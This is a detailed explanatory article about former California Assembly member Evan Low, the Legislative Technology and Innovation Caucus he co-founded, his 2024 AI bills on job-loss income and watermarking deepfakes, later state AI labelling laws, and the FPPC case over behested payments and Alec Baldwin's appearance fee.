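# Evan Low and California's Legislative Technology and Innovation Caucus on AI

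## Evan Low and the leaders of the Tech Caucus

Evan Low is a Democratic politician from Silicon Valley who served in the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's Legislature, from 2014 to 2024. In late 2015, Low and fellow Assembly member Ian Calderon founded the California Legislative Technology and Innovation Caucus, or Tech Caucus, a voluntary group of Assembly members and senators from both parties interested in the technology industry. Low co-chaired the caucus until he left the Legislature, and others have led it since.

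Many of the companies that build AI are based in California, whose lawmakers regulate the industry. The Tech Caucus's leaders say it teaches lawmakers about technology and protects a vital industry. Critics say it gives companies private access to the people who regulate them.

### From Campbell to the Assembly

Low grew up in Silicon Valley and studied political science at San José State University, according to Ballotpedia's *Evan Low*. He first ran for office in 2004 and lost a race for the city council of Campbell, a small city next to San Jose. He won a seat in the next election, at 23, and later became mayor, as he recalled in Metro Weekly's *Exclusive Interview*. The LGBTQ+ Victory Fund, a national group that supports LGBTQ+ candidates and that Low now runs, describes him as the first Asian American elected to Campbell's council and the youngest openly LGBTQ+ mayor in the nation.

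In November 2014 Low won the 28th Assembly District with 59.4% of the vote against Republican Chuck Page. He won re-election four times with at least 69% each time, the last in 2022 in the 26th District. Ballotpedia lists him in 2017 as chair of the Elections and Redistricting Committee and a member of the Business and Professions Committee, which handles bills on licensed trades and professions. He later chaired Business and Professions. FastDemocracy's *Evan Low*, which has a later list, shows him as an ordinary member of that committee again and as chair of a select committee on workforce and diversity in the innovation economy. He also chaired the Legislature's LGBTQ+ caucus and led its Asian Pacific Islander caucus, according to ASPIRE PAC, a political fund that backs Asian American and Pacific Islander candidates.

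### How a bill passes, and where a caucus fits in

Low therefore ran both committees and caucuses, but only the committees gave him formal power over bills. Once introduced, an Assembly bill goes to one or more policy committees, depending on its subject. Committee members hear witnesses, amend the text and vote, and a bill that does not win a majority goes no further. According to *Patrick Ahrens*, a profile in CalMatters' database of legislators, these standing committees do most of the policy work in the Capitol. A bill that would cost the state money must also pass the Appropriations Committee.

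The full Assembly votes next. Most bills need 41 votes, a majority of all 80 seats and not just of the members who vote, so being absent or not voting can have the same effect as voting no. A bill that passes goes to the Senate, where it goes through another round of committees and needs 21 votes out of 40. If the senators change the text, the Assembly must agree to the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature.

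One cybersecurity bill shows that a caucus post carries little weight in this process. Assembly Bill 581, by Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat from Thousand Oaks, would have required all state agencies to follow federal guidelines on reporting and sharing information about security flaws. It stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in the spring of 2021. It later reached the Senate, where the Appropriations Committee held it, and the California Air Resources Board's 2022 list of legislation records it as dead. Irwin was by then co-chair of the Tech Caucus, but the position gave her no way to get her bill out of committee.

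A caucus can hold briefings, bring people together and endorse bills, but it cannot hear, amend or block them. In late 2016, Low said the caucus would vote on a set of priorities for the coming session once members had introduced their bills. His comments appeared in *Tech Caucus Looks Ahead to Legislature's 2017-18 Session*, published by Techwire, a news service that covers government technology in California. Irwin described the earlier steps in a later Techwire interview, *Tech Caucus*. Members meet technology companies to learn about their work and often develop proposals from those meetings, and the caucus can then designate the proposals as priority legislation. By her account, companies can meet members before a bill exists, so any influence they gain through the caucus may begin well before opponents can testify at a public hearing.

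### Founding, members and mission

Techwire's *New Technology Caucus Shows Power of Industry, Young Lawmakers* lists the eleven lawmakers who formed the caucus, seven from the Assembly and four from the Senate. Nine were Democrats, including Assembly member Phil Ting of San Francisco and Senator Jim Beall of San Jose. The two Republicans were Senator Anthony Cannella of Ceres and Assembly member Ling Ling Chang of Diamond Bar. Low was 32, and Calderon, who represented Whittier in Los Angeles County, was 29. A month earlier, Low and Chang had launched the California Future Caucus for young legislators of both parties.

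Low gave his reasons in Techwire's *Low*, an interview from 2015. The project started with a complaint from technology companies in his district, which kept telling him how frustrating they found it to work with government at every level. He said they tended to come to the Capitol on the defensive, to explain how some bill would hurt them, and he wanted to replace "us versus them" with a partnership. He accepted that regulation was needed to protect the public, and said his own obligation was to the public's welfare. He also had demands for the industry, such as more diversity among senior executives, and he wanted the caucus to hold state agencies to the standards of private firms in their use of technology.

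Trade groups welcomed the news. The executive director for California at TechNet, which represents technology companies, tweeted that she was "thrilled". TechNet's *Why form a tech caucus?*, a guide for legislators in other states, offers help with finding a lawyer and names Low among the people who can share their experience. CompTIA, another trade association, sponsored the caucus's first reception, an evening event in downtown Sacramento that its members could attend free. The industry was therefore paying for the caucus's hospitality from the first such event. This was before the Foundation for California's Technology and Innovation Economy, a nonprofit tied to the caucus, was formed in 2017, and long before Low's dealings with that nonprofit led to a fine from the state's ethics regulator. The reception is weak evidence, however, of influence over anyone's vote.

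Techwire's *Two Dozen Lawmakers Join State Tech Caucus* lists the 24 members the co-chairs introduced in early 2016: 18 from the Assembly and six from the Senate, five of them Republicans. They included Irwin; Rob Bonta, a Democrat from Alameda who later became California's attorney general; and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from Hesperia who later went to Congress and led a House task force on AI. At that first meeting, members talked mostly about computer science in schools and keeping the state's lead in technology. Susan Bonilla, a Democrat from Concord, wanted California companies to lead in self-driving cars, and Bonta praised Uber for what it had done for his district. The caucus grew to 30 members about a year after its founding and 34 by early 2020, more than a quarter of the Legislature's 120 seats.

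Low at first presented the caucus's founders as young lawmakers who understood technology deeply. A year later, Techwire reported that only a handful of members had a background in the industry, and Low said that the caucus did not expect anyone to be an expert. He said that bills on driverless cars, drones and fees on streaming services came up every year, and that many members knew little about the technology or how regulation would affect it. He planned information sessions on those subjects.

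That is a fair argument for having a tech caucus, since legislators vote on thousands of bills and few arrive in Sacramento knowing how a drone or a fuel cell works. But Irwin describes caucus members learning from technology companies and other industries that rely on technology. If those companies do most of the teaching, the meetings that the leaders praise as education are largely the same ones that critics object to as access.

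The official mission has barely changed. The California Legislative Technology and Innovation Caucus still commits itself on its website to "learning about, protecting and promoting" the state's technology sector, the words that Low and Calderon used in 2015. Four goals follow:

- make policies that foster innovation;
- help the technology industry grow;
- educate the next generation so that it can lead in innovation;
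- keep high-tech businesses competitive, with their headquarters in California.

The four listed goals do not include protecting the public from harm by technology, but individual members have gone further. Melissa Melendez, a Republican Assembly member, told Techwire that lawmakers and the industry should also protect consumers, especially their privacy. Low included privacy and consumer protection in his long-term aim for the caucus, and Irwin spoke of retraining workers whose skills automation makes obsolete.

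### The 2024 race for Congress

Low gave up his Assembly seat to run for Congress in 2024, when Anna Eshoo retired after representing Silicon Valley for more than 30 years. In a Ballotpedia candidate survey, he cited the founding of the Tech Caucus among his qualifications and said he hoped to work on AI discrimination and cryptocurrency in Washington.

California puts all candidates for a House seat on one primary ballot, whatever their party, and the top two go on to November. Eleven people ran in the March primary. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat and former mayor of San José, came first. Low and another Democrat, Joe Simitian, tied for second in the first count with 30,249 votes each, which would have put all three on the November ballot. After a recount, Low took second place by five votes, 30,261 to 30,256.

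The public broadcaster KQED called the contest between the two remaining Democrats "contentious" in a headline. One issue that divided them was Proposition 36, a ballot measure to increase criminal penalties. Liccardo won in November by 58.2% to 41.8%, and Low's Assembly term ended on December 2, 2024.

### The co-chairs

Three pairs of legislators, all of them Democrats and all from the Assembly, have led the caucus.

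| Co-chairs | Period |
|---|---|
| Evan Low and Ian Calderon | From late 2015, probably to the end of 2020 |
| Evan Low and Jacqui Irwin | By early 2022, to December 2024 |
| Jacqui Irwin and Patrick Ahrens | By 2025, to the end of the 2025–26 session |

Irwin most likely succeeded Calderon as co-chair at the start of the 2021–22 session, since Calderon had left the Assembly at the end of 2020. An undated Techwire interview with Irwin names her and Low as co-chairs. It dates from early 2022, because it mentions that her cybersecurity bill had stalled "last spring" and was still alive. Irwin also said in the interview, months before the release of ChatGPT, that the leaders had offered members a long list of possible topics the previous year and that there was now "obviously a very big interest" in AI.

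Irwin already had more standing in technology policy than the caucus post could give her. A former mayor of Thousand Oaks, she won her Assembly seat in 2014, the same year as Low, and had chaired the select committee on cybersecurity, according to CalTax's *Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin Is New Chair of Tax Policy Committee* (2022). The Climate Center's *Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin* also lists her as a member of the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and co-chair of a National Conference of State Legislatures task force on AI, privacy and cybersecurity. Of these roles, only her seat on the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives her a vote on bills before they reach the floor.

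Patrick Ahrens succeeded Low both in the Assembly and as a leader of the caucus. San José Spotlight reported that Ahrens had been Low's district director for a decade, and he still held that job when he ran for Low's seat in 2024. With Low's endorsement, he beat Tara Sreekrishnan by 56% to 44%. Ballotpedia's *Patrick Ahrens* says he took office in the 26th District on December 2, 2024, the day Low left. He was co-chair of the caucus by his first year as a legislator, according to a page on legislators for the 2025 summit, at which lawmakers meet company representatives.

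Irwin will also reach California's limit of 12 years in the legislature, counted across both houses, when her Assembly term expires on December 7, 2026. In August 2026, the caucus's website still listed Irwin and Ahrens as co-chairs and listed no successor to Irwin.

### Low at the Victory Fund

On March 4, 2025, the board of the LGBTQ+ Victory Fund named Low president and chief executive to succeed Annise Parker, who had led the organisation since 2017. He also runs its training arm, the LGBTQ+ Victory Institute. In early December 2026 he was under pressure but still held both posts.

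In October, Lavers (2026) reported in *Victory Fund board investigates former staffers' allegations against CEO Evan Low* that former employees had accused Low of bullying staff and mismanaging money. They had written to the board in August. The board hired outside lawyers, unanimously accepted their report in September and closed the matter. Three of the board's leaders, Falk, Pulchin and Katz (2026), defended the process in the *Washington Blade* article *The facts about Victory Fund's investigation and the path forward*, stressing that the inquiry had found no violation of law or policy.

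That finding does not establish that nothing happened. The Advocate's *LGBTQ+ Victory Fund’s next chair backs embattled CEO Evan Low* (2026) cites a recording obtained by *Politico* in which Katz told an October staff meeting that most of the allegations "were true in the sense that they occurred". *Politico* also counted more than 20 people who had left since Low took charge, including five vice presidents. Low said that he had cooperated with the investigation, that some of the claims were false and that others took events out of context. Christian Ulvert, the board's incoming chair, told The Advocate that Low had earned the board's support.

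## Low's case for promoting AI and labelling its output

Evan Low has long argued that government should learn from technology companies, help them grow and regulate the specific harms they cause. The economic part of the argument dates from the founding of the Tech Caucus. In his 2015 interview with Techwire, he credited the industry with lifting California out of "the troubling times" and said the caucus would support bills that create jobs.

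Low discussed how government responds to innovation in CALinnovates' *Evan Low Looks At Government Through A Millennial Lens*, a podcast recorded in autumn 2016 whose host works for a technology advocacy group. He said that innovation is disruptive and government is slow, so companies and their customers move ahead of the rules and a clash follows. He recalled asking a state senator to support a bill on ride-hailing, who replied, "I'm sorry, what is Uber?"

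Low wanted the two sides to talk earlier. He said companies working on driverless cars had gone to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which could not set up a framework for them without direction from the Legislature or the governor. Other states were offering such companies "the red carpet" and tax incentives. He also listed questions that drone rules would have to settle, such as how far drones must stay from homes and which ones owners must register so that the authorities can trace them after an accident. In both cases he saw regulation partly as a way to get a product onto the market.

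### Uber, Lyft and the taxis

Low had already applied this approach to ride-hailing. In the introduction to a 2017 interview, the Los Angeles Times described him as the leader of a coalition of young Democrats and Republicans who had helped Uber and Lyft win favorable laws. Taxi companies complained that they faced much stricter rules than their new competitors. Low responded with AB 650, which would loosen the rules for taxis and leave those for Uber and Lyft unchanged. According to an article carried by the Center for Jobs, the bill would simplify licensing, background checks and insurance, move regulation from local governments to the state, and let taxi companies set their own prices.

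The bill is good evidence that Low leaned towards lighter regulation. He chose to even up the competition by removing rules from taxis rather than adding rules for Uber and Lyft, an approach that had made little progress in Sacramento. In January 2018 he also held a public conversation with Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer about how California could foster innovation, which his office publicised as *Assemblymember Low Talks Transportation with Lyft Co-founder* (2018).

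He sounded tougher in San José Spotlight's *Evan Low talks cannabis, holding tech accountable and higher office*, an interview that appears to date from June 2019. He said "We cannot leave tech unchecked" and complained about privacy agreements that nobody reads and advertisements that follow people across websites. He wanted companies to tell customers how their data is used. He also blamed the industry's growth for worsening housing shortages and traffic. He still wanted to keep the companies in California, and described the task as supporting innovation while holding them "equally accountable".

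### Low on AI

Low's early public comments on AI came in social media posts. In one, he reported that the Tech Caucus had just held a briefing on AI with Microsoft, Google and Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, and that there was "uniform agreement on the need for regulation". The post is undated, but it appears in a University of Pittsburgh archive of legislators' posts from February 2020 to May 2023, so the briefing may have come before or after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

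People can agree that AI needs regulation without agreeing on the rules, and two of the three speakers came from companies that would have to follow them. In another post, Low recommended a framework for reducing AI bias published by BSA, a trade association for software companies. He took the risks seriously, but much of the advice he shared on managing them came from the industry.

During his 2024 run for Congress, Low promised a Silicon Valley "Acceleration Agenda" of "market-forward policies" to advance AI and digital currency, along with a tax system focused on growth. The San Mateo Daily Journal, which quoted the plan in June 2024, called his published technology policies thin. He said more about cryptocurrency than about AI, and wanted new cryptocurrency rules to replace securities laws from 1933. He suggested using AI to predict wildfires and find sources of pollution in written answers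 for San José Spotlight's *On the Record*. He told the Daily Journal that AI's effect on jobs concerned him most, though few of the voters he met raised it.

That concern had already led Low to introduce AB 3058 in February 2024, which stated the Legislature's intent to create a basic income for workers replaced by AI. In March he amended it into a pilot programme that would pay $1,000 a month for 12 months to people who had lost their jobs to automation or AI and had used up their unemployment benefits. The Legislature would have had to fund the programme separately. Workers could claim that AI had caused their layoff without their employer confirming it, but the state's Employment Development Department would have had to agree, and the bill gave the department no test for identifying such layoffs. The bill failed after Low cancelled its first hearing on April 8, according to CalMatters'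 *AB 3058* (2024).

### What AB 3050 would have done

Low's other AI bill of 2024, AB 3050 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence*, 2024), dealt with watermarks and deepfakes. A watermark is a visible or hidden mark showing that AI made a piece of content. A deepfake is audio or images made or altered by AI that seem authentic but show people saying or doing things they did not.

Low defined AI as a machine or software with "the capacity to mimic human cognitive functions", such as learning and problem solving, which lets it do tasks that normally require human intelligence. The definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, but the watermark rule applied only to content that AI produced, including text, images and audio. Even then, the content had to meet one of three conditions:

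- it impersonates a specific person or group;
- the entity that produced it presents it as original material, such as a song, an artwork or news;
- it meets criteria that the California Department of Technology would set.

The second condition is hard to apply because "original" could mean either made by a human or not copied. The third would have let the department extend the law to almost any AI content, since Low put no limits on the criteria.

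The department would also have written the standards for watermarks. At a minimum, each watermark had to include "digital content provenance", which state law defines as the verifiable chronology of a piece of content. Starting one year after the department issued its standards, no "AI-generating entity" could create covered material without a compliant watermark. Low set no deadline for issuing the standards, so the department could have delayed the requirement indefinitely.

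A separate clause covered deepfakes that use someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without permission. Whoever made one would have to compensate the people it harmed for the losses they could prove, known as actual damages. This clause did not depend on the watermark standards and had no one-year delay. The department could also impose a civil penalty of $250 to $500 on an AI-generating entity that broke any part of the law.

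Suppose a skincare company uses AI to make a video of a famous actor praising its face cream, without the actor's knowledge. Because the video impersonates a specific person, the company would have to watermark it once the watermark rule took effect or face a penalty of up to $500. Even if the company marked the video, it could still owe the actor damages, because the damages clause applied to both marked and unmarked deepfakes. If the actor proved a loss of $200,000, perhaps the usual fee for an endorsement, the company would owe that amount.

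But the actor already had a better claim under an older California law, which makes anyone who knowingly uses a person's voice or likeness in advertising without consent liable for damages and any profits from that use. If the fake endorsement had earned the company $1 million, the actor could seek that money under the older law but not under AB 3050. Low's clause would have added more protection outside advertising, such as for a teacher shown in a fake video by someone with nothing to sell, though the teacher would still have had to prove actual damages.

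### Problems with the drafting

The bill was unclear about who had to comply. It defined an AI-generating entity as any entity that "generates, creates, or otherwise produces" AI material. That describes the skincare company that ordered the video, and arguably also the developer whose software made it. The difference matters because a small advertiser cannot easily build a watermark into another firm's software.

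The treatment of individuals is also unclear. The deepfake clause refers to an "entity or individual", which implies that an individual is not an entity. A person working alone would therefore probably have escaped both the watermark rule and the penalty. The clause makes individuals liable for damages, but the next sentence, which sets the amount, mentions only entities.

Low also did not say whether the penalty applied to each item. A company that released 10,000 unmarked images would owe between $2.5 million and $5 million if it were penalized for each image. If it were penalized only once, it would owe at most $500, which is too little to influence any sizeable business.

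AB 3050 also had no exception for satire. Its definition of a deepfake excluded obvious cartoons, which do not falsely appear authentic, but might have covered a realistic parody. In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire", and said two days later that it was meant as satire. Under such a law, Harris could have sued the video's maker if she could show damages, and the court would have had to decide how far the constitutional right to free speech protected the video.

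AB 3050 failed before legislators had to settle these questions. The Assembly referred it to its Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and its Judiciary Committee on March 21, 2024, and CalMatters' *AB 3050* (2024) lists no hearing, amendment or vote. The reason it failed is not on record. Other members had similar bills that year, and Government Technology's *California Lawmakers Float Bills to Reduce AI Election Risks*, which mentioned Low's bill, noted that lawmakers often drop their bills or merge them with others.

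### The election deepfake laws

AB 3050 appears to be the only bill on deepfakes that Low wrote. The bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor lists him as a co-sponsor of SB 896, a 2024 law on generative AI, but other Assembly Democrats wrote that year's three laws on election deepfakes. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024) names them:

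- Marc Berman wrote AB 2655, which requires large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content;
- Gail Pellerin wrote AB 2839, which bans people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made election material for a set period around an election;
- Wendy Carrillo wrote AB 2355, which requires campaign advertisements to disclose their use of AI and gives enforcement to the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's campaign finance and ethics regulator.

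Newsom signed all three on September 17. About two weeks later, a federal judge temporarily blocked one that allowed people to sue over election deepfakes (Axios, 2024). By June 2026 the courts had blocked both Berman's law and Pellerin's, leaving only Carrillo's disclosure rule. These rulings against restrictions on deceptive political content suggest that Low's deepfake clause, which had no exception for satire, would also have faced a challenge.

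### The watermark bills that followed

Requirements to label AI content have done better, though the most ambitious bill failed. AB 3211, by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, would have required AI companies to put hidden watermarks in their output, make them as hard to remove as possible, and test them with outside experts. Large platforms would have had to label what users posted, and makers of cameras and other recording devices would have had to offer watermarks for genuine footage. The maximum penalty was $1 million or 5% of a company's annual global revenue, whichever was greater. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) lists a privacy group, Oakland Privacy, and a coalition of industry groups among the bill's opponents.

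The bill that became law in 2024 was Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act. It removed the main uncertainty in Low's draft by placing the labelling duty on whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Those developers had to put hidden provenance data, which records a file's origin and alterations, in images, video and audio. They also had to offer users a visible label and a free tool for checking whether their system had made a file. The labelling rules exempted text, which Low had included.

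Wicks's AB 853, enacted in 2025, delayed the start of Becker's law from January to August 2, 2026. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains that the bill also extended the law to large online platforms from January 1, 2027. Recording devices will be covered from 2028. Both extensions had been part of Wicks's AB 3211, which failed a year earlier.

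| Bill | Who has to act | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3050 (Low, 2024) | Any "AI-generating entity" | $250 to $500 | Failed |
| AB 3211 (Wicks, 2024) | AI companies, platforms and device makers | Up to $1 million or 5% of global revenue | Failed |
| SB 942 (Becker, 2024) | Developers of systems with over a million monthly users | $5,000 per violation | In force since August 2, 2026 |
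| AB 853 (Wicks, 2025) | Adds large platforms and device makers | $5,000 per violation | Platforms from 2027, devices from 2028 |
| SB 1000 (Becker, 2026) | Developers of publicly accessible systems of any size | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | In force since September 30, 2026 |

When SB 942 took effect, neither Meta nor Google answered questions about whether it was complying, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). Becker was already revising the law by then. His SB 1000 became law and took effect on September 30, 2026. It removed the million-user threshold, so the hidden-data rule now applies to almost every generative AI system open to the public in California, where compliance is technically feasible. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities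 are exempt until 2029.

SB 1000 also ended the requirement to offer a visible label. Becker argued that visible labels can lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is real. TechNet, the trade group that had welcomed the Tech Caucus in 2015, called visible labelling "unfeasible" and backed the bill on condition of further changes. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a policy group that had sponsored AB 3211, also gave conditional support but objected to ending the requirement, because visible labels are the easiest way for ordinary people to see where content came from.

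Hidden marks also have weaknesses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) warned that screenshots, file compression and editing software can strip watermarks fairly easily. Someone can also falsely mark a real photograph as AI-made by passing it through an AI system that changes nothing else. SB 1000 requires hidden data to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard that current technology may not meet.

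The final version of the revised law lets the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels sue companies that fail to comply (CalMatters, 2026). It gives a person shown in a deepfake no right to damages, so that part of Low's proposal has no equivalent in the state's labelling rules.

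## Company money, the summits and the ethics case

For years before Low wrote his bills on AI, technology companies paid to meet Tech Caucus members at private conferences. The money went to the Foundation for California's Technology and Innovation Economy, a nonprofit that three of Low's associates formed in 2017. Critics objected to the sale of access, while participants said the sessions were informative and legislators asked hard questions. Low insisted he had followed the law, but in 2025 he accepted that he had broken it and paid a $106,000 fine.

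According to CalMatters, the Foundation's three founders were Gina Frisby, Low's chief of staff; Alina Hernandez, an Assembly employee who worked with him on the LGBTQ+ caucus; and Gilbert Wong, who had helped launch his first Assembly campaign. Ian Calderon, then the caucus's other co-chair, said in early 2020 that he had not known the Foundation existed. The Foundation seems to have been more Low's operation than a joint project of the caucus.

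### Why a nonprofit can take unlimited sums

In February 2020, CalMatters explained that a donor could give a California legislative candidate no more than $4,700 but could give a nonprofit any amount. The cap covers money for election campaigns, which charities may not support. When a politician asks a company to give to a charity, the law treats the money as the charity's and doesn't limit the amount.

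California calls such a donation a behested payment and relies on disclosure to control it. Once a donor has given $5,000 or more in a year at an official's request, the official has 30 days to report who paid, how much, to whom and for what purpose. Voters can then judge whether the donor wanted something in return.

A politician can benefit from a behested payment without receiving the money. Tracey Frazier Wigglesworth, a former enforcement lawyer at the FPPC, the state's ethics regulator, told CalMatters that these payments can build relationships with donors and raise an official's profile. In November 2018, for example, Apple gave the Foundation $35,000 to sponsor its annual conference, where Low was a leading figure. The payment was more than seven times the 2020 cap on a campaign donation.

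Payments of this kind to nonprofits controlled by California legislators and their staff rose from $105,000 in 2011 to $2.9 million in 2019. Low reported raising $505,000 for the Foundation while he was in the Assembly.

### The 2020 summit

The Foundation's main event was its annual Technology and Policy Summit. Reporter Laurel Rosenhall described the 2020 summit in a CalMatters investigation that also ran as San Jose Inside's *How the Tech Caucus Courts Silicon Valley with Charity*. At least 16 lawmakers spent two days that February at a Marriott hotel in Cupertino, in Silicon Valley. The invitation set out what companies would get for their donations:

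- $10,000 to attend, including dinner with lawmakers at a steakhouse;
- $25,000 to place someone on a panel;
- $50,000 to choose a panel's topic and moderate it.

The agenda covered internet service during power cuts and the effects of AI and gig work on jobs. Executives from the delivery companies Postmates and Instacart spoke while their industry was fighting a new law that required it to treat workers as employees. Low let Rosenhall watch for about 20 minutes. The next day, organisers had hotel security remove her before lunch.

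Other caucuses hold policy retreats with outside speakers, but they usually choose the speakers themselves. Lorena Gonzalez, who chaired the Latino Caucus, said its members could not do serious policy work "if someone else was setting the agenda". Jessica Levinson, a law professor and former president of the Los Angeles Ethics Commission, thought the summit looked like a place for donors to buy face time and control over the discussion.

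Low denied that donors drove the agenda. One organiser said the top price was negotiable and that nobody had paid it. Carl Guardino, who ran a business association called the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, moderated a panel on transport and said no one had asked him for money. He called the substance "incredibly strong" and said legislators had spent much of the session on hard questions. These replies suggest that the Foundation did not apply its price list strictly, but they do not explain why it offered topics for sale. Low declined to answer further questions about the invitation.

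It is harder to show that the summits changed votes. Democrats who had attended the conference voted for the gig-work law that the companies opposed. Gonzalez, who had written the law, said she trusted her colleagues to hear both sides. But a company might persuade a legislator to soften a bill or not to introduce one, and neither would show up in a voting record.

The Foundation also spent far more on legislators than it had planned. In its application for tax-exempt status, it said it expected to spend about $75,000 a year on the summit. For 2019 it reported spending $470,183 on "educating legislators about developments within the technology industry", including $73,000 in grants. The only charitable donation in its 2018 tax filing was $10,000 to a community college foundation, where Wong was also on the board.

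### The missing donors

Low reported raising $290,000 for the Foundation in 2017 and 2018 from donors that included Uber, Walmart and technology trade associations. He stopped filing these reports in 2019. Low told Rosenhall that he no longer did the fundraising himself and had hired a legislative employee to do it outside her Capitol job. He believed he had to report a payment only if he had personally asked for it. "We are completely compliant with the law," he said (CalMatters, 2020).

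The law also covers payments that an official suggests, approves in advance or coordinates with others, and payments that the official's agent requests. Otherwise, an official could avoid reporting by having an employee make the call. Low's account also doesn't fit well with the $35,000 from Apple. The report on that money was due in December 2018, and he was still reporting payments to the Foundation earlier that year.

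The FPPC opened an investigation on the day Rosenhall's story appeared. In May 2020 Low reported the payments from Apple, Facebook and AT&T. Frisby told the Assembly Rules Committee that the payments "were only recently identified as behested payments". She was well placed to identify them earlier, since she was the Foundation's treasurer and the contact on Low's reports.

The investigation took five years. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Stipulation, Decision and Order* (2025), the settlement that Low accepted, lists 16 late reports covering $227,500. Five of the payments, worth $97,500, went to the Foundation:

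| Donor | Date of payment | Amount | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Manuel Band of Mission Indians | February 2018 | $5,000 | 65 |
| Cox Communications | March 2018 | $17,500 | 41 |
| Apple | November 2018 | $35,000 | 527 |
| Facebook | April 2019 | $10,000 | 359 |
| AT&T | January 2020 | $30,000 | 86 |

All five donors gave the money to sponsor the summit. The other 11 payments went to two LGBTQ+ organisations: $75,000 to a foundation tied to the Legislature's LGBTQ+ caucus, of which Low was president, and $55,000 to the advocacy group Equality California.

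Low blamed the pandemic for some of the delays, saying his staff were working remotely and received the information late. He offered that explanation only for the five payments to Equality California, which were five to eight days late, and not for any of the Foundation's donors.

The FPPC's investigators found no evidence that Low meant to hide the late reports. They considered him negligent because he knew the rules and had missed deadlines in three different years. The investigators reached a very different conclusion about the Foundation's spending on a celebrity guest.

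### Alec Baldwin's two appearances

In October 2019 Danielle Sires asked a talent agency which celebrities could speak at the coming summit. Sires led the Foundation's fundraising as a contractor and also worked for the Assembly's Business and Professions Committee, which Low chaired. The agency offered Alec Baldwin, who was playing Donald Trump on *Saturday Night Live*, for $150,000 plus airfare. Sires then proposed that he also appear at Low's Lunar New Year party, a campaign fundraiser on the evening of February 7, 2020. The two sides settled on $220,000 plus travel for both events.

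According to the Fair Political Practices Commission, Sires asked the agency to put the party in a separate contract and call that appearance voluntary. The agency objected that the appearance was not voluntary, pointing out that if Baldwin stayed away from the party, "he would still be paid his full fee". After more emails, with suggestions from the Foundation's lawyers, the agency drew up two contracts. One required Baldwin to appear at both events for $220,000. The other covered the same events but listed the fee as "Voluntary Appearance". Frisby signed both for the Foundation, Low and his campaign.

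The Foundation paid the whole fee, and travel brought the cost to about $227,049. Baldwin had divided his time evenly between the events, so the FPPC held the campaign responsible for half, or $113,524.50. The campaign reported none of it. At the end of 2020, Low closed the campaign committee, declared that it had no debts and moved about $2.5 million to his next campaign.

Investigators first treated the $113,524.50 as a donation from the Foundation to the campaign. That would have been 24 times the legal limit, and federal tax law bars charities from supporting candidates. The Foundation's lawyer, Stephen Kaufman, told CalMatters that it "did not make any contribution or provide any other benefit" to the campaign. The final settlement treats the money as a debt that the campaign owed the Foundation and failed to report, and names only Low and his campaign committee as violators.

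That outcome partly supports Kaufman, because the FPPC did not find that the Foundation had made an illegal donation. But his denial of "any other benefit" is hard to accept. Companies had given the Foundation money for a policy conference, and it used its funds to cover a six-figure bill for Low's fundraiser and bring a celebrity to the event. The campaign repaid the bill only as a condition of the settlement.

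In April 2023, Low told investigators that he had not been involved in the booking and that Baldwin had come to the party of his "own accord". He later said he had believed in good faith that the appearance was voluntary, and cited a Facebook post from the time in which he had described it that way. He also said the campaign had always intended to repay its share. The last two claims are hard to reconcile, because a campaign that believed Baldwin was volunteering would have had nothing to repay.

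After the FPPC filed a formal accusation in January 2025, Low admitted that he had known about the spending and failed to disclose it on time. CalMatters reported that he had "admitted trying to conceal payments", which goes somewhat further than the settlement. It was the FPPC's enforcement staff who found an intent to conceal, based on the emails, the second contract and the Facebook post. Low did, however, agree that the settlement accurately summarized the facts.

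Low's motive is unclear. Steve Glazer, a former Democratic senator who led the Senate Elections Committee, noted that Low had begun 2020 with $2 million in his campaign account and faced an easy race. Glazer found it "baffling" that the Foundation would help a campaign that did not need it.

### The fine

The FPPC can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, so Low faced a maximum of $115,000 on 23 counts. It approved the $106,000 settlement on April 10, 2025 (Fair Political Practices Commission, 2025). Low paid the full $5,000 on each of the 20 counts connected with Baldwin and $2,000 on each of the three counts for late reports.

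Low therefore paid only $6,000 for hiding from the public, however carelessly, who had given $227,500 at his request. The FPPC based that amount on the case of William Dodd, a state senator it had fined in January 2023. A later case against Governor Gavin Newsom, which the Fair Political Practices Commission (2026) settled in June 2026, cost him much more per report:

| Official | Late reports | Fine for late reports | Average per report |
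|---|---|---|---|
| William Dodd (2023) | 27 | $7,500 | $278 |
| Evan Low (2025) | 16 | $6,000 | $375 |
| Gavin Newsom (2026) | 18 | $31,500 | $1,750 |

The difference comes mostly from how the FPPC counted violations. It charged Newsom separately for all 18 reports, but charged Dodd only for his five largest payments and grouped 11 of Low's into three counts. Low's rate per count was higher than Dodd's because he had closer ties to the recipients and had filed some reports much later. Late reporting is common, and Low's penalty for it would have attracted little notice by itself. His case was unusual because it also involved the concealment of Baldwin's fee.

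### The summits after 2020

The Foundation kept holding summits during the investigation. In August 2022 it invited companies to a Napa Valley resort, charging $10,000 to attend, $20,000 to speak on a panel or $35,000 to choose a topic and a moderator. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Why are lawmakers luring tech lobbyists to wine country before social media* (2022) objected to the timing, because legislators were about to cast their final votes on bills to regulate social media and cryptocurrency, and the industry was trying to weaken or kill those bills. Organisers would not say which companies were paying or which legislators would attend. Kaufman said the Foundation's money paid for scholarships that helped teachers learn to code.

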